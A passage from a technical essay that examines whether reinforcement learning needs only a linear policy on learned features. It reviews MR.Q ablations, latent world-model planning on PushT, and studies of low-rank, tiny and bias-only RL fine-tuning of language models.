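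When the object was always in the same place, the agents with codes succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, while the agents with images succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object's position and orientation varied, the agents with codes succeeded nearly 40% of the time, and the agents with images learned nothing useful.

This supports the claim that a good representation leaves RL with much less to learn. The policy that used the codes had two hidden layers, so the result doesn't show that a linear policy would be enough. The agents that used images also had a different network, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

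McInroe and colleagues then projected the activations of the policy networks onto three dimensions and coloured each point by reward. Points with similar rewards lay close together in the trained networks and in an untrained network that received the codes, but not in an untrained network that received images. However, the reward in this task mostly measures how close the gripper is to the object, so we'd expect the same pattern from any code that changes smoothly with the gripper's position, whether or not a linear policy could use it.

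### Walking robots

Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) and Mania and colleagues (2018) found that linear policies were competitive with neural networks on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. However, the inputs to these policies were variables that the simulations' designers had chosen, such as joint angles and velocities, rather than learned features.

Given the right variables, a linear policy is enough for these benchmarks. This is probably because the robot has one goal (moving forward), its actions are continuous, and it repeats a small range of postures, all of which favour linear policies.

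This makes the benchmarks a lenient test of the linear-RL argument. Suppose a network learned to walk from camera images, and a linear policy on one of its middle layers walked equally well. We would learn that the layer encodes something like the joint angles and velocities linearly, but little about whether policies are linear in tasks like Sokoban, where nobody expects a linear function of the board to work.

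These results also do not show that a neural network trained to walk has learned a linear policy, because a network can earn the same reward with a very different policy.

Ha and Schmidhuber note that when earlier researchers gave an agent hand-made inputs such as angles, positions and velocities, a small network easily learned to drive. Much of the difficulty lies in extracting those variables from pixels.

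### Training features so that values are linear

More recent work has tried to learn features in which the value function, rather than the policy, is close to linear. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) present the MR.Q algorithm. They suspect that model-based methods do well mainly because learning a model produces good features, and that planning matters less. MR.Q therefore learns features by prediction but never plans.

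It has two encoders. The first turns an observation s into a latent state z_s, and the second combines z_s with an action a into a vector z_sa. The policy uses z_s, and the value function uses z_sa.

The theory starts from a value function that is exactly linear, Q(s, a) = z_sa·w, for a fixed policy. There are two ways to find the weights w:

- Temporal-difference learning adjusts w until z_sa·w agrees as well as possible with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action.
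- A linear model first fits weights w_r that predict the reward from z_sa, and a matrix W that predicts the next z_sa from the current one. It then adds up the predicted future rewards, which gives w = w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that both ways lead to the same w, following a 2008 result by Parr and colleagues. To see why, let each row of a matrix Z be the features of one state and action in the data. Let Z′ contain the features that came next, and r the rewards. Least squares gives

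W = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀZ′ and w_r = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀr.

The infinite sum satisfies w = w_r + γWw. Multiplying both sides by ZᵀZ and rearranging gives

Zᵀ(Zw − r − γZ′w) = 0,

which is exactly the condition under which temporal-difference learning stops changing w.

For example, suppose the only feature is a number x that halves at every step, the reward is x and the discount is 0.9. Fitting the linear model gives w_r = 1 and W = 0.5, so the value weight on x is the sum 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + … ≈ 1.82. Temporal-difference learning converges to the same weight, the solution of w = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × w.

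The shared answer can be wrong even when the theorem holds. Suppose the reward is x² instead, and half of the data has x = 1 and half has x = −1. The best linear prediction of the reward is then 0 everywhere, so both methods give w = 0, even though the true value is about 1.29x².

A second theorem bounds the error in the value by the total error of linear maps in predicting the reward and the next features, divided by 1 − γ. This bound can be very loose. With a discount of 0.99, weights of at most 1, and 500 features each predicted to within 0.001, the bound is still 50. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is half the maximum possible value of 100.

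The bound suggests a loss for training the encoders,

(z_sa·w_r − r)² + λ‖z_sa W − z_s′a′‖²,

where z_s′a′ is the vector for the next state and action. If this loss reached zero everywhere, the value function would be exactly linear in the features.

### What MR.Q uses in practice

Fujimoto and colleagues don't train on this loss, for two reasons. The target z_s′a′ depends on the agent's next action, so it keeps shifting as the policy improves. The encoders can also make the targets easy to predict by making all features nearly the same. MR.Q instead predicts the next latent state z_s′ and computes that target with an older copy of the encoder.

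With these changes, the value need not be linear in the features even when the loss is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a weaker result. If z_sa determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state, then some function of z_sa, which may be arbitrarily nonlinear, gives the correct value. This condition on z_sa is much like the self-prediction condition of Ni and colleagues.

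MR.Q learns features meant to have an approximately linear relationship with value, but the final algorithm uses a nonlinear value network on z_sa. Its policy is a feedforward network on z_s, and nothing in the training makes it linear.

MR.Q predicts the next latent state with a linear map, but its dynamics aren't linear either, because a nonlinear network first computes the map's input, z_sa, from the latent state and the action. The prediction has the form z′ = M g(z, a), where g can be almost any function. The matrix M is the last layer of a nonlinear predictor, and is linear only in the trivial sense that the last layer of a policy network is.

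Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with a single set of hyperparameters on 118 tasks: 5 walking and running tasks from the Gym benchmark, 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC), the same 28 tasks with images as input, and 57 Atari games. MR.Q had the highest average score on both versions of DMC and came slightly behind a specialised method on Gym. DreamerV3, a model-based method with 40 times as many parameters, scored higher on Atari.

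### What happens when the value function is linear

Fujimoto and colleagues then changed one part of MR.Q at a time. The table shows how each change affected the average score. A difference of 1 equals the score of TD3 (a standard RL algorithm) on Gym, the maximum reward on DMC, and human performance on Atari.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | DMC, state variables | DMC, images | Atari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
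| Linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Predict z_s′a′ instead of z_s′ | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| No older copy of the encoder | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| All three of the changes above | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |
| Nonlinear prediction of next state and reward | −0.01 | −0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Encoder trained only through the value function | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |

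Making the value function linear hurt performance badly on all four benchmarks, and in each case more than removing the predictive training of the features. On DMC with state variables, the modified agent can't have averaged more than 0.42 out of 1.

In the fifth row, a more flexible predictor brought no improvement. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that an approximately linear relationship with the value may therefore matter more than extra capacity. But this row changes only the prediction of the next state and reward, and the predictor already contains a nonlinear encoder, so further nonlinear layers had little to add. The first row tests the value function itself, and its result is evidence against their suggestion.

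The first row doesn't show that values are far from linear in MR.Q's features. The agent learned its linear value function from scratch and trained its policy on that function's estimates, so early errors in the estimates could have made the policy worse. A less demanding test would fit a linear function to the value network of a fully trained MR.Q agent and measure how much of the variance in its values the fit explains. The design study doesn't include this measurement, so "approximately linear" describes the aim of the method, not an observed property of its features.

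The fourth row is closest to the original theory because it combines the linear value function with the loss that should make values linear. It gave the worst results, but it also removes the older copy of the encoder, and that change alone makes results much worse. A fairer test of the theory would use a linear value function with the theoretical target and keep the older copy, but the table doesn't include that combination.

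Linear policies do well on simulated walking tasks in Gym, while a linear value function in MR.Q failed badly there. These results are compatible, since the linear-quadratic regulator also has a linear policy and a nonlinear value function. But the two kinds of experiment use different features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) describes a second algorithm of this kind, ULD. Its losses and theorems closely match those of MR.Q, which the paper doesn't cite. ULD's value network is also nonlinear. ULD averaged 835 out of 1,000 on DMC with state variables, compared with 783 for the model-based method TD-MPC2. On Atari, it averaged 2.54 times the human score, compared with 3.74 for DreamerV3.

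ULD adds little independent evidence because the two methods are so similar. Acharjee and Ravindran report no ablations, so we can't tell how a linear value function would have affected performance. They also describe their tests inconsistently, giving 23 DMC tasks and 43 Atari games in the text but 28 and 57 in the tables.

An agent with good features can still fail at tasks that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives no reward until the player has made a long series of correct moves, ULD scored 50 and DreamerV3 scored 1,310. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise say that MR.Q isn't equipped for such tasks. The binary tree of Du and colleagues is an extreme case of the same difficulty.

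### Codes that are easy to read but hard to plan with

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that have equally good linear probe scores but don't support equally good control, which suggests that linear decoding alone doesn't make control easy. The paper's main task is PushT, in which an agent pushes a block across a surface to a target position and angle.

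The experiments used several versions of a world model called LeWM, all with the same architecture and a latent state of 192 numbers. LeWM learns to predict its next latent state, and its loss also includes LeJEPA's Gaussian term, SIGReg. Some versions had extra losses. One, an inverse dynamics loss, trains a small network to predict the action from two consecutive latent states. Another trains a network to predict the demonstrated action from the latent states of the current observation and the goal.

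The agents have no policy network. They plan as follows:

1. The agent receives an image of the goal and encodes it as a latent state.
2. It draws 300 random sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict the latent state at the end of each.
3. It ranks the sequences by the distance between that latent state and the goal's.
4. It keeps the best 30, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for 30 rounds before acting.

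Wang and colleagues also measured how well the ranking in the third step agrees with reality. They drew 64 random sequences, carried each out in the simulator, and compared the ranking by latent distance with the ranking by true distance from the goal. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the results after one pass through the training data:

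| World model | Probe for state, R² | Rank correlation | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With inverse dynamics | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With four extra losses | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| With inverse dynamics and goal action | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| Without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

The probe detects the complete failure in the last row. Among the other four versions, it can't distinguish an agent that fails half the time from one that almost always succeeds.

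The cart shows how this can happen. Suppose the goal is to be at rest at the origin. One plan ends at rest at p = 5, and another ends at p = 0 with v = 1. If the latent state is (p, v), their distances from the goal are 5 and 1, so the agent prefers the second plan. If the latent state is (p, 10v), the distances are 5 and 10, so it prefers the first. A linear probe can recover position and velocity perfectly from either latent state, because in the second case it can divide 10v by 10.

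Wang and colleagues give a bound for this. If the encoder scales distances by factors between μ and L, and the world model predicts perfectly, then latent distance is guaranteed to rank two plans correctly only if one plan's true cost is more than L/μ times the other's. For the code (p, 10v), L/μ is 10. Prediction errors increase the required margin.

The inverse-dynamics loss seems to improve distances in LeWM's latent space. The correlation between the size of an action and how far the latent state moved was −0.03 in plain LeWM and 0.38 with the added loss.

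Better ranking explains only part of the improvement in success. Adding the goal-action loss to inverse dynamics raised success from 64.0% to 92.7%, while the rank correlation stayed at about 0.41. Among the 30 sequences that remain at the end of planning, the correlation was close to zero for every version. The experiments don't identify what else accounts for much of the gain.

Wang and colleagues trained one model per configuration, so the gap could partly reflect luck in training. The gap also shrinks with more training. After ten passes through the data, their best version succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published 96% for LeWM. On Reacher, the simulated arm, the extra losses raised success only from 82.0% to 84.0% after one pass. Still, plain LeWM already had a probe score of 0.90 when it was failing half of its attempts, so its code became linearly readable well before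 it became useful for this planner.

This is good evidence that linear decoding doesn't predict ease of control in general, but weaker evidence against linear policies. A planner that uses distances is sensitive to how the latent state scales each variable, but a linear policy can adjust its weights to compensate. If velocity is ten times too large, the policy can give it a weight ten times smaller.

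One of the study's probes is a linear map that predicts the demonstrated actions from the latent states of the present and the goal. This makes it a linear policy, although nobody ran it as one. Its R² was between 0.77 and 0.80 for the four working versions. A researcher could let the map control the agent and record how often it succeeds. It might do well, or it might fail because the demonstrations sometimes go left around the block and sometimes right, and the average of the two runs into the block.

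### Replacing the later layers of a trained agent

None of the experiments above replaced the later layers of an ordinary RL-trained agent with a linear map, which is the test described in the first section. Taufeeque's group came close with the logistic regression for their Sokoban agent. But the regression's input came from layers where the plan was already complete, and its accuracy measures how often it matched the agent's actions, not how much reward it would earn.

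A full version of the test could work like this:

1. Choose a layer where probes and interventions show that the agent represents the state of its environment.
2. Run the agent, record that layer's activations together with the final action scores, and fit a linear map from one to the other.
3. Let the agent act in new levels with the linear map in place of all later layers.
4. Report the share of the reward that survives, (linear − random) / (original − random), where each term is an average return.

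If the original agent earns 900, a random one 100 and the linear one 700, the linear agent keeps 75% of the original's gain over random play. Agreement with the original agent's actions can't replace this measurement. If a linear policy in Sokoban makes the puzzle unsolvable on 1% of moves, it gets through 100 moves without doing so only 37% of the time. In a driving game, the same rate of small steering errors might barely lower the score.

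The linear policy will also get into situations that the original agent avoids, which the training data doesn't cover. The researcher can record the original agent's actions in those situations, add them to the data and fit the map again. Without this step, the linear policy could score low because of missing data, even if the original agent's policy is nearly linear.

Two comparisons would help interpret the result. An MLP fitted to the same data should recover nearly all of the reward, and if it doesn't, the problem is the fitting rather than the linearity. A linear map from the same layer of an untrained network should do much worse, though the CarRacing results with random features show that it may not.

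The choice of layer matters most. In the horn task, for example, a linear map would fail from a layer that encodes only position and velocity, but succeed from a later one that also encodes p². The researcher should therefore repeat the test at every layer and compare where the state first becomes linearly readable with where a linear policy first keeps most of the reward. If both happen at the same layer, the second step of the linear-RL argument holds for that agent. If the linear policy first works at a much deeper layer, the layers in between compute something that the list of weights leaves out.

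Even if the score is low, a different linear policy might do well from the same layer. To test this, the researcher can freeze the layer and train the linear map further with RL. Starting from the fitted weights instead of random ones makes this training less likely to fail only because the reward is hard to find.

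## Language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

The claim that RL only has to learn a simple function of the latent state is most plausible for pretrained language models. Researchers have mostly studied it indirectly, by limiting what RL can change in the network or by measuring what it changed.

### How RL fine-tuning works

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the probability of each token. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If 4 of 32 solutions are correct, the average is 0.125, so each correct solution gets a weight of 0.875 and each wrong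 one gets −0.125. If all 32 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the studies below, works roughly like this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to copy given solutions.

### Adapters of rank one

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it, W′ = W + BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is called the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for activations x the layer's output changes by b(a·x). This change is always along b, and its size depends only on the component of x along a. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 1 requires training 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million.

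*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA adapters are enough to match full fine-tuning in RL. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and on MATH, a harder set, both methods reached the same peak accuracy at their best learning rates, within the noise of RL. Training Qwen3-8B on the larger DeepMath dataset also went almost identically for full fine-tuning and adapters of different ranks. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind when the dataset was large.

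"LoRA Without Regret" argues that a small update can be enough in reinforcement learning because the reward provides little information. On MATH, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per solution, training provided at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapters had 3 million parameters. This explains why the update can be small, but not why the policy would be linear, since a single bit could determine which of two very complicated procedures a network uses.

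Other studies partly agree. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL. The model solved 43.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which is competitive with other RL-trained versions of the same model. But *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 40.5% for rank-1 LoRA and 42.5% for standard LoRA. It also finds that VeRA and IA³, two methods that train only vectors, do poorly, and concludes that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

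*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA's performance under GRPO was stable at low ranks and collapsed abruptly at high ones. A high-rank adapter can represent every update that a low-rank adapter can, so the collapse must come from the training process. The rank at which training succeeds is therefore an unreliable measure of how complex the necessary change is.

### Thirteen trained numbers

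*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can train far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. TinyLoRA recombines the two strongest directions of each weight matrix using fixed random matrices. RL trains only the coefficients on those random matrices, and many layers can share the same coefficients.

With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. The results on harder problems are more informative. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K:

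| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the Instruct model about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. For the Math model, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the gain, and even 100,000 gave only 80%. VeRA trains far more parameters than TinyLoRA, so having too few probably isn't why it did poorly.

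RL was much more effective than SFT at this size. On GSM8K, training 120 parameters gave 95% accuracy with RL but only 84% with SFT. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines had chosen Llama for its GSM8K and MATH tests because of this concern.

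### One constant vector per layer

An even simpler change is to add the same vector to a layer's activations at every token, whatever the text is. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one such vector for each layer with RL and froze all the original weights. The table gives accuracy in percent when they trained and tested on the same dataset:

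| Model | GSM8K, before | All weights | Vectors | MATH, before | All weights | Vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered about 80% or more of the gain in every case. But the lowest starting scores are probably poor measures of mathematical ability. An answer earned a reward only if it was inside a "boxed" command, so a model that solved the problem but didn't use this format scored 0. Learning the format could account for much of the gain from 0.6% to 73.8%. The instruction-tuned Llama model is a better test because it started at 66.0%, and its vectors matched full fine-tuning exactly on GSM8K.

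The vectors beat full fine-tuning by 7 points on MATH for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of training fewer parameters. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning might have done better with others.

### Sparse updates and their rank

The other approach is to let RL update any weight and see which ones change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. However, the update to each matrix had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. They also repeated two training runs with the unchanged weights frozen from the start. The resulting models did as well as the originals or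 slightly better, and no weight differed from its value in the original model by more than 0.0001.

A change to a weight matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only about 0.02% of the entries, but the change has rank 4,096. A rank-1 change can affect every entry. Mukherjee and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the LoRA results. Full fine-tuning may make a high-rank change even if a rank-1 change would have worked equally well.

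Later work disputes how much these measurements show about RL. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about eight significant bits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size disappear in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 for the stored value to differ, and because RL uses small learning rates, its updates can be smaller than that.

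To test whether rounding explains why RL leaves many weights unchanged, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, and most of the sparsity disappeared. With a measure designed for bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL. They argue that rounding isn't the whole explanation, because RL runs on different data tend to change the same parts of a given model. In one block of layers, the overlap between changed weights was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of separately trained RL models are nearly orthogonal. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

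Rounding also affects the rank. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that a random matrix has nearly full rank too. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The stable rank, a more informative measure, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. If one singular value is 10 and 99 others are 1, the rank is 100 but the stable rank is 199/100 ≈ 2.

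For the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, Altaf counted 92% of the directions as nonzero, compared with 99% for a random matrix. But the stable rank was 26 times lower than for a random matrix, and only 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A matrix described as "nearly full rank" may therefore consist of a few strong directions and a lot of rounding error.

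Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested whether the strong directions are enough to reproduce the accuracy of full RL training. They kept only the strongest direction in each matrix of the full RL update and rescaled it to the size of the whole update. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The paper also describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, which is a different quantity. If RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the reduced update gives 79.2%, it keeps 99% of the accuracy and 96% of the gain. The result is still good evidence that a rank-1 change is nearly sufficient, even when RL was free to make a more complex one. Updates from SFT and distillation needed more directions.

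Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest direction changes almost linearly during training, and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports roughly linear changes in most weights and token log-probabilities. This linearity over training steps is unrelated to whether the policy is linear in the latent state.

### Four different claims

These findings concern four claims that are easy to confuse:

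- Few weights change: RL leaves most entries of the weight matrices as they were.
- The weight change has low rank: in each matrix, RL changes how the network responds to only a few directions.
- A constant vector suffices: adding the same vector to the activations, whatever the text, gives most of the benefit of RL.
- The policy is linear in the latent state: the score for each token is a linear function of the activations at some named middle layer.

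Only the last claim is the second step of the linear-RL argument. The first three could be true without it. If RL changed nothing, for example, they would hold trivially, and the policy would be as nonlinear as before.

A small network shows that this is still the case when RL does change the policy. It controls the horn from the cart example. Its input is (p, v, 1), where the 1 is a constant, and it has two layers:

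1. The first layer computes the latent state z = (p, v), using a matrix with two rows and three columns.
2. The second layer computes h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, −z₁), which add up to |z₁|.

The score for sounding the horn is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ = 1.5 − |p|, and the score for silence is 0, so the horn sounds at p = −1, 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward changes so that the horn should sound only within one unit of p = 3. RL can achieve this by changing a single weight in the first layer, the one from the constant input to z₁, from 0 to −3. The latent state becomes (p − 3, v) and the score becomes 1.5 − |p − 3|, so the horn sounds at p = 2, 3 and 4.

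This update changes one of the first layer's six weights and has rank 1, out of a maximum of 2. It adds the constant vector (−3, 0) to the latent state. The policy still isn't linear in the latent state, because the horn is silent at p = 1 and p = 5 but sounds between them, at p = 3. The change in the score, |p| − |p − 3|, isn't linear either, because it is −3 for p below 0, rises between 0 and 3, and stays at 3 from there on.

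The second layer causes this by applying a nonlinear function to the shifted activations. A language model with dozens of layers can do far more with a constant vector. So the third step of the argument, that RL has very little to learn, may hold even though a person can't read the resulting policy as a list of weights.

The size and rank of a weight change are also poor predictors of its effect. Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B that matched the size, and in one version also the singular values, of its real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update produced a working assistant.

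### What the trained vectors do

A constant vector is easiest to interpret at the last layer, where it raises or lowers each token's score directly (apart from a final normalisation). Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that the last-layer vector acts mostly on the first token of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Changing the first token can have a large effect because each later token depends on it. For example, a response that begins with "Step" is likely to continue as a worked solution.

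One layer earlier, the vector already works partly through the MLP, a nonlinear part of the network. The vector makes words about the solution process more likely and leaves the attention patterns largely unchanged.

For earlier layers, Sinii and Gorbatovski's group compared each vector with the output directions of individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 was closest to words about correctness, and the one at layer 30 was closest to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". At layer 2, the closest tokens included programming terms and names like "Pelosi". The group acknowledges that this method ignores what later layers do to the vector, so the tokens closest to the layer 2 vector may have little to do with that vector's effect.

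### Whether RL adds new abilities

These findings support the view that RL mostly reweights abilities the model already has. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 26 bytes, far too little to store methods for solving mathematics problems. If they raise accuracy substantially, nearly all the necessary knowledge must already be in the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL may mainly change the style of responses, for example by making them longer.

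We can make "reweighting" precise for RL with a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty (measured by KL divergence), the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and R is the reward. With β = 0.25, the weight of every correct response grows by a factor of about 55. If the original model solved a problem 10% of the time, the best policy solves it 86% of the time.

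This formula also determines how the score of each token should change. If q is the chance that the original model would finish with a correct answer after choosing a token, that token's score should rise by log(1 + 53.6q), plus a constant shared by all tokens. The ideal change is linear in the latent state only if log(1 + 53.6q) is, which is a claim about a value function. Neither the rank of the weight change nor the success of a constant vector tests that claim.

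The claim that reinforcement learning (RL) reweights a language model's outputs can be trivially true, because the model gives every possible text some probability, so any policy is a reweighting of the original one. The claim is informative only if the model already finds correct solutions often enough for RL to reinforce them. With 32 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success, compared with 0.3% for a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time.

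Long training runs could gradually move this limit. Suppose a problem has two parts and the model solves each 5% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.25% of the time. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate on each part to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 81% of the time. Further RL can then build on solutions that the original model almost never produced.

The share of weights left unchanged by long training runs varies between models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues studied two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Only 36% to 38% of their weights were unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for three models that started from the same weights and trained only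 on mathematics or code. The longer training, the broader training data or both may explain this difference.

Thinking Machines predicts that low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because that model's 5.3 million training episodes provided at most about 5.3 million bits of information. Even if a small update is enough, it could still combine existing skills into a new one. Researchers could test whether a long training run has done this by taking problems that the trained model solves reliably and giving the original model thousands of attempts at each.
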